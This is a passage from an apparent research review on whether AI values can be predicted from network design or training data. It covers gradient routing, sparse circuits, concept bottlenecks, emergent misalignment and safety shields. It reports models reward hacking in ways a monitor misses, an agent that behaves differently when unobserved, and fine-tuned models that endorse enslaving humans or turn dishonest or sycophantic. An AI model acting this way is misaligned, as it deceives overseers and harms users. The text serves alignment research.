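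The theory of shortcuts suggests a reply, that ambiguity is easier to handle when it is known and can be counted. Marconato and colleagues argue that understanding what causes shortcuts makes it possible to tell risky tasks from safe ones before training. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between "pedestrian" and "red light". Their method checks whether the rules leave only one possible reading.

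In the driving example, a developer who found 27 readings could add the pedestrians-only task, list the four that remain and see that all of them detect pedestrians correctly. The developer would not know which of the four the network would learn, but could predict that a network with perfect answers on both tasks would not confuse pedestrians with red lights. An ordinary network trained on the same images has no named symbols, so a developer could not make a comparable list of possible meanings for it.

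The forecast depends on several assumptions. The correct answer must depend only on the listed concepts, and the images must show those concepts clearly. The network's answers must also be nearly perfect, but the system tested on real driving images scored only 71.4. To keep the calculation manageable, countrss assumes that the network processes separate objects separately. It also matters that the rules are fixed, because the final layer of a concept bottleneck usually learns its own, which can allow many more shortcuts. In that case, even accurate concepts do not ensure that the system has learned the right rules.

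If some symbols remain ambiguous, developers can at least find out which ones. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and pushes them to interpret the symbols differently while still giving the right answers. In the driving example, one network might report pedestrians as red lights and another might report red lights as pedestrians, but they would agree on green lights. The disagreement shows, without any concept labels, that "pedestrian" and "red light" are unreliable, so people can label those two concepts first. Agreement is weaker evidence that a symbol is reliable, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

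## Modular and legible neural networks

Built-in symbols can lose their intended meanings during training. Modular and sparse networks depend less on meanings assigned in advance. Designers divide a network into parts, or remove most of its connections, so that an auditor can find out what each part does. If a goal were located in one known part, an auditor could inspect that part and a developer could delete it.

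### Do modules divide the work as intended?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, used artificial tasks in which they knew the right way to divide the work. Each task mixed between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, a network received two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a label saying which rule *c* applied. The correct answer was

*y* = *α*_c *x*₁ + *β*_c *x*₂

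so each rule had its own pair of multipliers. For the numbers 1 and 2, a rule with multipliers 1 and 1 gives 3, while a rule with multipliers 3 and −1 gives 1. An ideal modular network would use one module for each rule. The researchers compared four designs:

- **Single network:** no modules.
- **Free modules:** each module sets its own share of the answer, based on the numbers and the label.
- **Label-only modules:** the shares depend on the label alone.
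- **Assigned modules:** the researchers give each rule its own module.

In a study of about 20,000 small models, assigned modules usually performed best, especially with many rules. Free modules beat the single network only slightly, because some modules handled several rules while others did almost nothing, a problem called collapse. One measure of collapse is 1 − *R* × (the share of the least-used module), where *R* is the number of modules. It equals 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when at least one is never used. Collapse grew worse as the number of rules rose, and it also occurred in label-only modules.

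Free modules can compute everything that assigned modules can, so they could have divided the work ideally, but training did not produce that division. Even if it had, the network would not have been fully predictable. The researchers counted any one-to-one match between modules and rules as perfect specialization, so an auditor would still have to examine each trained network to learn which module handled which rule. The researchers knew this before training when they assigned the modules.

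The study used models that were tiny by current standards, and it tested arithmetic-like rules rather than values. It still gives a reason to doubt that a modular design alone will put a goal in a location that designers can predict.

### Why "experts" are not readable modules

Many large language models already contain modules of a sort. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many small networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Developers use this design mainly because it reduces computation. As with free modules, training determines what each expert does.

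The evidence suggests that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't divide work by subject, with one for law and another for medicine. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use whatever the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts specialize in narrower operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It also finds that experts are easier to interpret than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks, and that the difference is larger when the router uses a smaller fraction of the experts for each token.

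Two studies from November 2026 find further structure inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* looks at individual neurons, the small units that make up each expert, and picks out those linked to exactly one subject. If 10% of all these single-subject neurons are linked to law, but 20% of those in one expert are, that expert's "enrichment" for law is 2. The study found enriched experts for every subject in every layer it examined, although the experts themselves were mixed. *SAE Interprets MoE* extracted about a million features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. In every layer, more than half of these features had exactly one dominant expert, which could differ between features.

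These findings are compatible with the standing committee. A feature can belong mainly to one expert while that expert holds thousands of unrelated features. To learn what such an expert does, an auditor would have to study its features one by one, and the division of the network into experts would be of limited help. The specialization in these studies also concerns subjects and language operations, not what a model pursues when options conflict.

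### Choosing where a network learns something

Gradient routing lets designers assign each module a role without writing its contents. Ordinary training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error on an example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets the adjustment through, and a value of 0 blocks it. The whole network still processes the example, but training on it changes only the weights in the part the designers chose.

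In one test, a small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. The researchers routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the other. They then trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the 5–9 half alone. It could redraw 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same picture every time.

Routing can also gather related material that nobody labelled. In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal signal. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this absorption. They suggest that once one part of the network has useful features for a topic, that part reduces the errors on related examples, which leaves less for the other parts to learn.

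Their closest test of goals put an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond to reach and a ghost to avoid. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, and in some episodes the trainers could not tell which object it had reached. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight, but to go to it when it was nearby and not under oversight. The researchers then gave the agent one module for each object. When they knew which object it had reached, they updated only that object's module. Otherwise, they trained the whole network normally. After training, they used only the diamond module.

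This worked to some extent when only 1% of squares were under oversight. At 5%, the diamond module did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. Cloud and colleagues had decided before training which part they would remove, unlike the researchers who fixed the *Pong* agent by deleting the enemy from its list of objects. But the game had only two possible goals, and the method works only if the remaining module still behaves sensibly on its own.

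### Gradient routing in larger models

The first attempts to scale up had mixed results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to a small part of a model with 700 million parameters and then deleted that part. At first, the deletion damaged the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on dangerous biology. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two biology examples, the error on biology remained 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised passages to certain neurons. The model was worse than a standard one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and the harm from removing them grew as training went on.

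Later versions did better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) finds that unlabelled examples of the target knowledge mostly update the part of the network set aside for it, and that the separation appears to improve in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A large shared core handled everything else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as training a new model without that subject's data.

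The method's advantage was largest when labels were missing. With labels on only half of the data, Roland and colleagues compared how well models handled the subjects they were supposed to lack. The routed model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained with the labelled data filtered out did as well as an ordinary model at 85%, because the unlabelled examples still taught it the subject. Other text also teaches a model much of what it needs to predict a virology paper, which helps explain why the routed model still reached 60%.

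These experiments removed knowledge rather than values. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This matters here because developers do much of their deliberate shaping of a model's values at that stage.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing during post-training to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. They added two sets of new neurons to a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, only the neurons marked for deletion learned from it. Otherwise, both sets learned.

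One of their small experiments shows why routing might work better than a penalty. A model earned reward for answering simple questions, plus a little extra for using words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised what the monitor detected, the model learned to use "indeed" every time. Routing does not change the reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to the undetected word.

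In a larger experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles. It could also cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one of them.

| Training method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26% of attempts, in a way the monitor misses |
| Same added neurons, no routing, one set deleted | About 22% |
| Routing, before deletion | Up to 38% |
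| Routing, after deletion | Nearly zero |

The routed model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version where cheating was impossible. The experiment provides evidence about values in a narrow sense, because it put the intended task and the reward in conflict and measured which one the model pursued. The results come from eight seeds for routing and three for the other methods. The seed can matter a lot, since two of the three runs without any safeguard collapsed.

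It is less clear that routing captured a general tendency to cheat. In the puzzles, the model found the detectable method first and had little reason to look for others, so undetectable cheating never became established. This does not explain some of the small experiments, where the model used undetectable methods throughout training and deletion still reduced them. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence for absorption in these cases. They also report that routing can fail if what the model learns from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected cheating. Routing often reduces performance on the real task somewhat. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties backfire, so the comparison does not show how often penalties would fail elsewhere.

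The largest model had 32 billion parameters and learned from recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat, the trained model did so on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, so the test could not distinguish the methods well. Each method had only one training run. Ignoring the prompt may not be desirable either, since a developer may want a model that follows such an instruction.

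### Removing most of a network's connections

With gradient routing, designers know where something is in a network, but they may still be unable to interpret the contents of each part. In an ordinary language model, a concept is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training transformers, the standard design for language models, with most of the weights fixed at zero.

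After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across the network.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit needed 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects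 a quotation mark and another records its type. A later component copies the type to the end of the text, where the model needs it.

Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes on another task, deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Suppose two open brackets each give a signal of 1, and the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.1. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the answer is right. After 40 tokens, it has fallen to 0.05 and the model closes only one bracket. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would cause this error. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Like the diagnosis of the DistShift agent from its decision tree, this prediction came from reading the trained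 model, so it is evidence of legibility and not a forecast from the recipe.

A small circuit can still misrepresent how the model works. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on most of the tasks it tried, then checked whether they behaved like the full model. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. The search for a circuit used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it was not relying on the opposite of the second name. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed on those sentences.

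The search for circuits had the same kind of ambiguity as training in CoinRun. An auditor who trusted one of these circuits would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The search could even find a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. These results are stronger evidence against the method of extracting circuits than against sparse training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports that two models can seem to share most of a circuit or very little of it, depending on how researchers break ties between equally important components.

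One way to avoid the search is to interpret the remaining weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can state and check the meaning of a substantial fraction of these weights, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Sheng and Fu trained sparse models with about 416 million parameters, including those fixed at zero, but only on artificial proof exercises. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, it is still difficult to keep a model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

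None of these experiments looked for a goal. In a comment on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers could train a sparse model to mirror an ordinary model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking, instead of building a sparse model of everything. They have tried this mirroring on simple Python tasks. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and carried that change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

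### Language models with named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network easier to read by naming its units in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added one to existing language models that classify texts. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each category and got between 208 and 476 per task. A separate program scored how closely each text matched each concept, and they trained the bottleneck to reproduce those scores. A final layer then predicted the category from weighted sums of the bottleneck's scores.

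The table compares these models' accuracy with that of RoBERTa, the ordinary model they were built on, after standard training for the same task.

| Task | Bottleneck | Bottleneck, corrected scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

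With corrected scores, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy. But the correction relies on knowing the text's correct category, because it sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different one. If "great acting" is listed as a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting scores zero on it. The unit named "great acting" may partly learn to detect positive reviews in general, which is a form of concept leakage. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts, as people understand them, are enough for the task.

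Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with a bottleneck that could detect toxic requests and let users steer its replies. The largest model of this kind, from Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), is much bigger, with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes its central component as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret. The model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Structure at this scale therefore doesn't have to be as enormously inefficient as sparse weights.

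The designers did not choose all of those concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that the model formed without instruction, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These probably help the model perform well, since no list made in advance could cover everything in ordinary text. But the designers could not have listed all the model's concepts before training, and an auditor has to work out afterwards what many of them mean.

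Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closest to testing a model's values. When Steerling-8B produced harmful text, such as instructions for making explosives, the developers traced the output to particular concepts and training documents. They then suppressed those concepts while the model was running, steering it away from the harmful answer without retraining. Developers can use this method to directly correct an output that someone has already noticed. The method reveals less about what the model would pursue in a new situation, because a concept can be active for many reasons. For example, a model may use its concept of honesty when it tells the truth, writes a story about a liar, or works out how to seem honest.

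## Experiments on shaping language models' values through training data

Most developers shape a language model's values by fine-tuning it, not by building structure into the network. They take a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. If they could tell from those examples which values would result, they could make the predictions that hand-built structure has mostly failed to provide, without the drawbacks of sparse weights or lists of concepts. Recent experiments show that fine-tuning can change far more than the examples cover, but researchers can partly predict those changes.

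### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks, as expected. The researchers also asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some stated that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

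Training on the same insecure code did not have a similar effect when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. An assistant that adds a security flaw to a user's program without warning is acting maliciously, and training on thousands of such answers may make a model more like a malicious assistant in general.

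As in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one rule. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" are both consistent with all 6,000 training answers, and the model's learned prior influences which rule it learns. But Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are scattered and serve no particular goal. About four in five of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned, so it is doubtful that the model had acquired a stable set of bad values.

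How misaligned a model appears depends on the test. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Models trained to misbehave only after a trigger word look harmless until someone uses that word. Similarly, the maze agents' goals seemed nearly uniform until Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one.

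Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. It became misaligned too, so safety training is not the cause. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the corresponding assistant model, but the comparison is rough. Because the base model answered everything with code, the researchers had to embed their questions in a program, where a harmful answer and an insecure line of code can look alike.

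In December 2025, several of the same researchers described a stranger effect they called weird generalization. They fine-tuned models to give outdated names when asked for a species of bird, and GPT-4.1 began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reported that the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and not significant in the small Qwen3-8B. Because the same kind of data affected these models differently, nobody could have predicted all the results from the data alone. A developer who tested the bird names on a small model first might have concluded that they were harmless.

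### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could have learned to write insecure code without otherwise changing. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the model's behavior also changes outside coding. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

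Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the rate. If a schedule had led to a narrow solution, its model would have fitted the financial data at least as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100. With only 24 questions it was about 16 points, but it shrank as the researchers added questions, so it was probably noise. The search covered one model and one dataset, and other methods might find a narrow solution.

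A broad change can be easier than a narrow one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model has two weights. It multiplies each weight by a different feature of the question and adds the results to get its output. Question A has the features (1, 0) and question B has (0.6, 0.8). Fine-tuning has to raise the output on A by 1.

| Change to the two weights | Effect on A | Effect on B | Distance moved |
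|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: (+1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Narrow: (+1, −0.75) | +1 | 0 | 1.25 |

Ordinary training on A alone makes the broad change because that is the shortest way to reach the target. Latent policy gradients rely on the same geometry, so training on a red cross also raised the value of a red ring.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general version. When fine-tuning on a few examples moves the weights only slightly, the average squared change in the model's other outputs is at least roughly

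constant × *γ*² × (average squared change on the fine-tuning examples)

Here *γ* measures the overlap between the weight changes needed to fit the examples and those that affect the other outputs. If the overlap is substantial, the other outputs must change too. Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weights close to their original values, but this does not remove the overlap, and in the table it would favour the broad change.

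The theorem assumes a squared-error measure of fit, and its bound weakens as the number of examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple non-linear models, which are very different from a language model trained on 6,000 programs. The theorem also gives only the size of the spillover, so nobody could have used it to predict that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis rather than change in some other way.

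### Can anyone predict the side effects?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. Machine-learning researchers who examined 64 of these datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The side effects of many of these datasets are deliberately hard to spot, so those of everyday training data may be easier to predict. But a developer has to think of possible side effects unprompted, whereas the researchers had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

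Other methods use measurements of the model, and they differ in how much they need to know in advance. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, need results from the finished model. They fine-tuned five models either to give unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, or to flatter users excessively. They then measured how often the behaviour appeared in that area and in others. The two rates were related by

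Φ⁻¹(rate in the other area) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained area)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The slope *β* describes how strongly an increase in one area carries over to the other. Suppose *α* is −1 and *β* is 0.5 for medicine and home repairs. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the repair rate would be 31%, and if the medical rate were 98%, the repair rate would be 50%.

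For each pair of areas, the five models fell close to a single line, even though one of them, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. When the researchers predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was the spread from extreme sports to medicine, where one model had a slope of 0.16 and the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Still, architecture seems to have had little influence on how far a trained behaviour spread, which counts against the idea that architecture is the natural place to control that spread.

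A developer could use such a line to reduce testing but not training, because the calculation requires the finished model's rate in the trained area. Fitting the line also requires results from models that someone has already fine-tuned and tested.

Zhang and colleagues predicted which questions a fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. They recorded the model's internal activations on each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its later answers would be, with an R² between 0.22 and 0.52. On a set of 1,414 everyday questions, this cut the typical error from about 26 points out of 100 to about 20. But they had fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. The results therefore show that the earlier model's activations contain information about which questions it will later answer harmfully, but a developer could not use the method before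 fine-tuning to predict whether there will be any harmful answers.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting, before fine-tuning, how the training data will change a model's behaviour. In one test, it predicted that the rate of an unintended behaviour would rise to 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Simple checks of the data's keywords and meaning predicted no effect. Although the method badly underestimated the size of the increase, it got the direction right, so it could still help a developer decide which datasets to examine first.

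### Forecasting how one value affects another

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come closest to forecasting values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested each trained model on scenarios where acting on one value conflicted with acting on another, to measure which it pursued.

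For each pair of values, Liu and colleagues calculated how much training on the first moved the model towards or away from the second, as a share of the largest possible move in that direction. Suppose a model at first acts on fairness in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training on honesty raises this to 70%, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If training lowers it to 45%, the score is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

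To forecast these scores, the researchers had each base model write responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. The difference between the model's average activations for the two sets is called a persona vector. If the vectors for honesty and fairness point in similar directions, training on one value should strengthen the other. This prediction doesn't require fine-tuning the model or knowing the test scenarios.

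The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects, where 1 would mean ranking every pair correctly. Comparing the written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. So a developer who reads two principles in a constitution and judges them to be related learns almost nothing about how training on one will affect the other. Methods of this kind could reach at most about 0.89, because they forecast the same effect in both directions, although training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

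A correlation of 0.45 is well above chance but leaves most of the differences unexplained, and it measures agreement on the order of the effects, not their size. Training another model may predict the effects better. An earlier report on the project, *may research note*, covered nine constraints, such as not telling white lies. The effects in one model had a correlation of about 0.32 with the persona vectors and about 0.63 with the effects in a second model trained on the same constraints. The learned priors of different language models appear to have much in common, which would let developers use a cheap model to forecast the effects in an expensive one. The weird generalization results are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since the bird names barely affected the smaller models.

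Real training mixes many values. Training the open model Olmo-3-7B to imitate chosen answers made it favour safety more. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, made it less safe again, even though its makers had curated the data. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed its values little. Comparing the training data with the model's activations predicted the order of such changes better than chance in most tests, but much of this success may reflect only whether the data encouraged the model to refuse requests. The comparisons did not predict the size of the changes.

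### Changing how far a lesson spreads

If forecasts remain rough, developers might limit what fine-tuning can change. Mukherjee and colleagues first tried common settings, including a penalty on large weights and a restriction that forces weight changes into a simpler form. For one model, these settings changed the slope *β* by at most 0.13. They reduced unsafe behaviour outside the trained area mostly by making the model learn less of it within that area.

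Restricting which layers could learn worked better. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For unsafe advice, training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of areas. Like gradient routing, this is a limit that designers impose by hand on an otherwise ordinary network, and it narrowed the effects of the data. It did not work for flattery, which spread to other areas almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer would therefore have to check each trait separately, and nobody predicted this difference between unsafe advice and flattery.

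Another approach is to shape the learned prior before fine-tuning begins. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects its later behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe two related attempts from the same year. Cho and colleagues trained models on documents about the desired principles before the usual alignment training, so that the alignment training would generalise better. Li and colleagues used artificial documents about a model that follows its written specification, to help training on one principle extend to the rest. This approach resembles H²RL's logic pretraining, which used designers' rules to shape a game-playing network and then removed the rules.

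The choice of values in a constitution may also affect how reliably a model keeps to them. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 small constitutions, each made of six values from their list. They then inserted a message that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models were more likely to do so if the persona vectors of their six values were similar (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relationship with the result. A developer could therefore use persona vectors to compare draft constitutions before training on them, though with only moderate accuracy.

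Training a model toward good values can still have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic and found that they made substantially more errors and became more sycophantic. The designers' intention was harmless and the training examples were consistent with it, but the designers had no forecast of what else training for warmth would change.

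### Architecture or initial weights?

Shaping a model through data puts the bias in its weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how far this can replace a bias in the architecture, using networks much smaller than language models. They trained 430 models across four architectures with meta-learning, a way of finding good starting weights. A network takes one training step on a small task, and the algorithm measures how well it then does on new examples of that task. The algorithm then adjusts the starting weights, and the size and direction of the step, so that a single step works better on later tasks. After thousands of tasks, the starting weights contain a bias suited to tasks of that kind.

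This bias almost erased the differences between architectures on simple concepts, such as "red and striped". With five examples of each new concept, all the networks classified between 82% and 86% of objects correctly. When they started from random weights, they classified between 64% and 73% correctly, even after 200 training steps.

The table shows a harder task, in which the networks had to recognise 20 handwritten characters from alphabets that were new to them, after seeing five examples of each character. An LSTM is an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time.

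| Architecture | Random starting weights | Meta-learned on all training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

After meta-learning on broad data, the transformer was nearly as accurate as the convolutional network, although its design assumes much less about images. With narrower data, the transformer's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points, compared with 5 for the convolutional network. The learned bias could replace the built-in one only when the new alphabets were similar enough to those used in meta-learning.

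Architecture did not always help either. In another task, the networks had to work out a divisor from examples of numbers and their remainders. They learned to do this for divisors up to 20, but every design failed on divisors from 21 to 40, with average squared errors above 50, compared with less than 0.3 on familiar divisors. One LSTM kept producing curves like those it had learned earlier, even though the new examples clearly fit a different curve.

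These experiments measure skill, not values. If values behave similarly, a value that a model holds only as a learned prior would be reliable in familiar situations but much less so in unfamiliar ones, where forecasts are needed. This favors building a bias into the architecture when a suitable one exists. Convolution, for example, suits images because a character keeps its meaning wherever it appears on the page. Nobody has found a comparable property of honesty that a designer could build into a network's layers, so for such traits the only alternative to a learned prior may be no useful bias at all.

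### A side effect found after deployment

Developers of the largest models still discover some of their models' values by observing the trained model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues describe a dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 that taught business skills and looked ordinary. After deployment, it was found to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8.

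More thorough testing before release may catch such a problem earlier, but only after the developer has paid for the training. A reliable forecast from the training recipe would let the developer change the recipe before training.

One such case is weak evidence of how good forecasts are in general, because successful forecasts would attract little attention. For example, a developer who drops a bad dataset early has no faulty model to report. A company can also do without a forecast if its tests would reveal the bad values before release. But ordinary questions did not reveal them in some of the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code.

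## Proofs about hard-coded constraints and explicit world models

Researchers have proved for several designs that a hard-coded constraint can rule out a behaviour if certain assumptions hold, whereas fine-tuning can only make the behaviour less likely. Most of these proofs are about limiting what a system does, whatever goals it has learned. A recent one is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a system with harmful goals.

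### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the method with a hot-water tank. An agent controls the tank's inlet valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The shield works in four steps:

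1. **Rule.** The designers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.
2. **Model of the environment.** The designers describe roughly how the tank behaves. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.
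3. **Safe actions.** A program treats the problem as a game against the environment, which may do anything the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to one of these states.
4. **Blocked action.** While the agent runs, the shield either offers it only the safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

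The program has to look ahead because the valve must stay open for three seconds once the agent opens it. In the worst case, 6 litres flow in during that time and none flows out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, which breaks the rule, while opening it at 93 could bring the level only to 99. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

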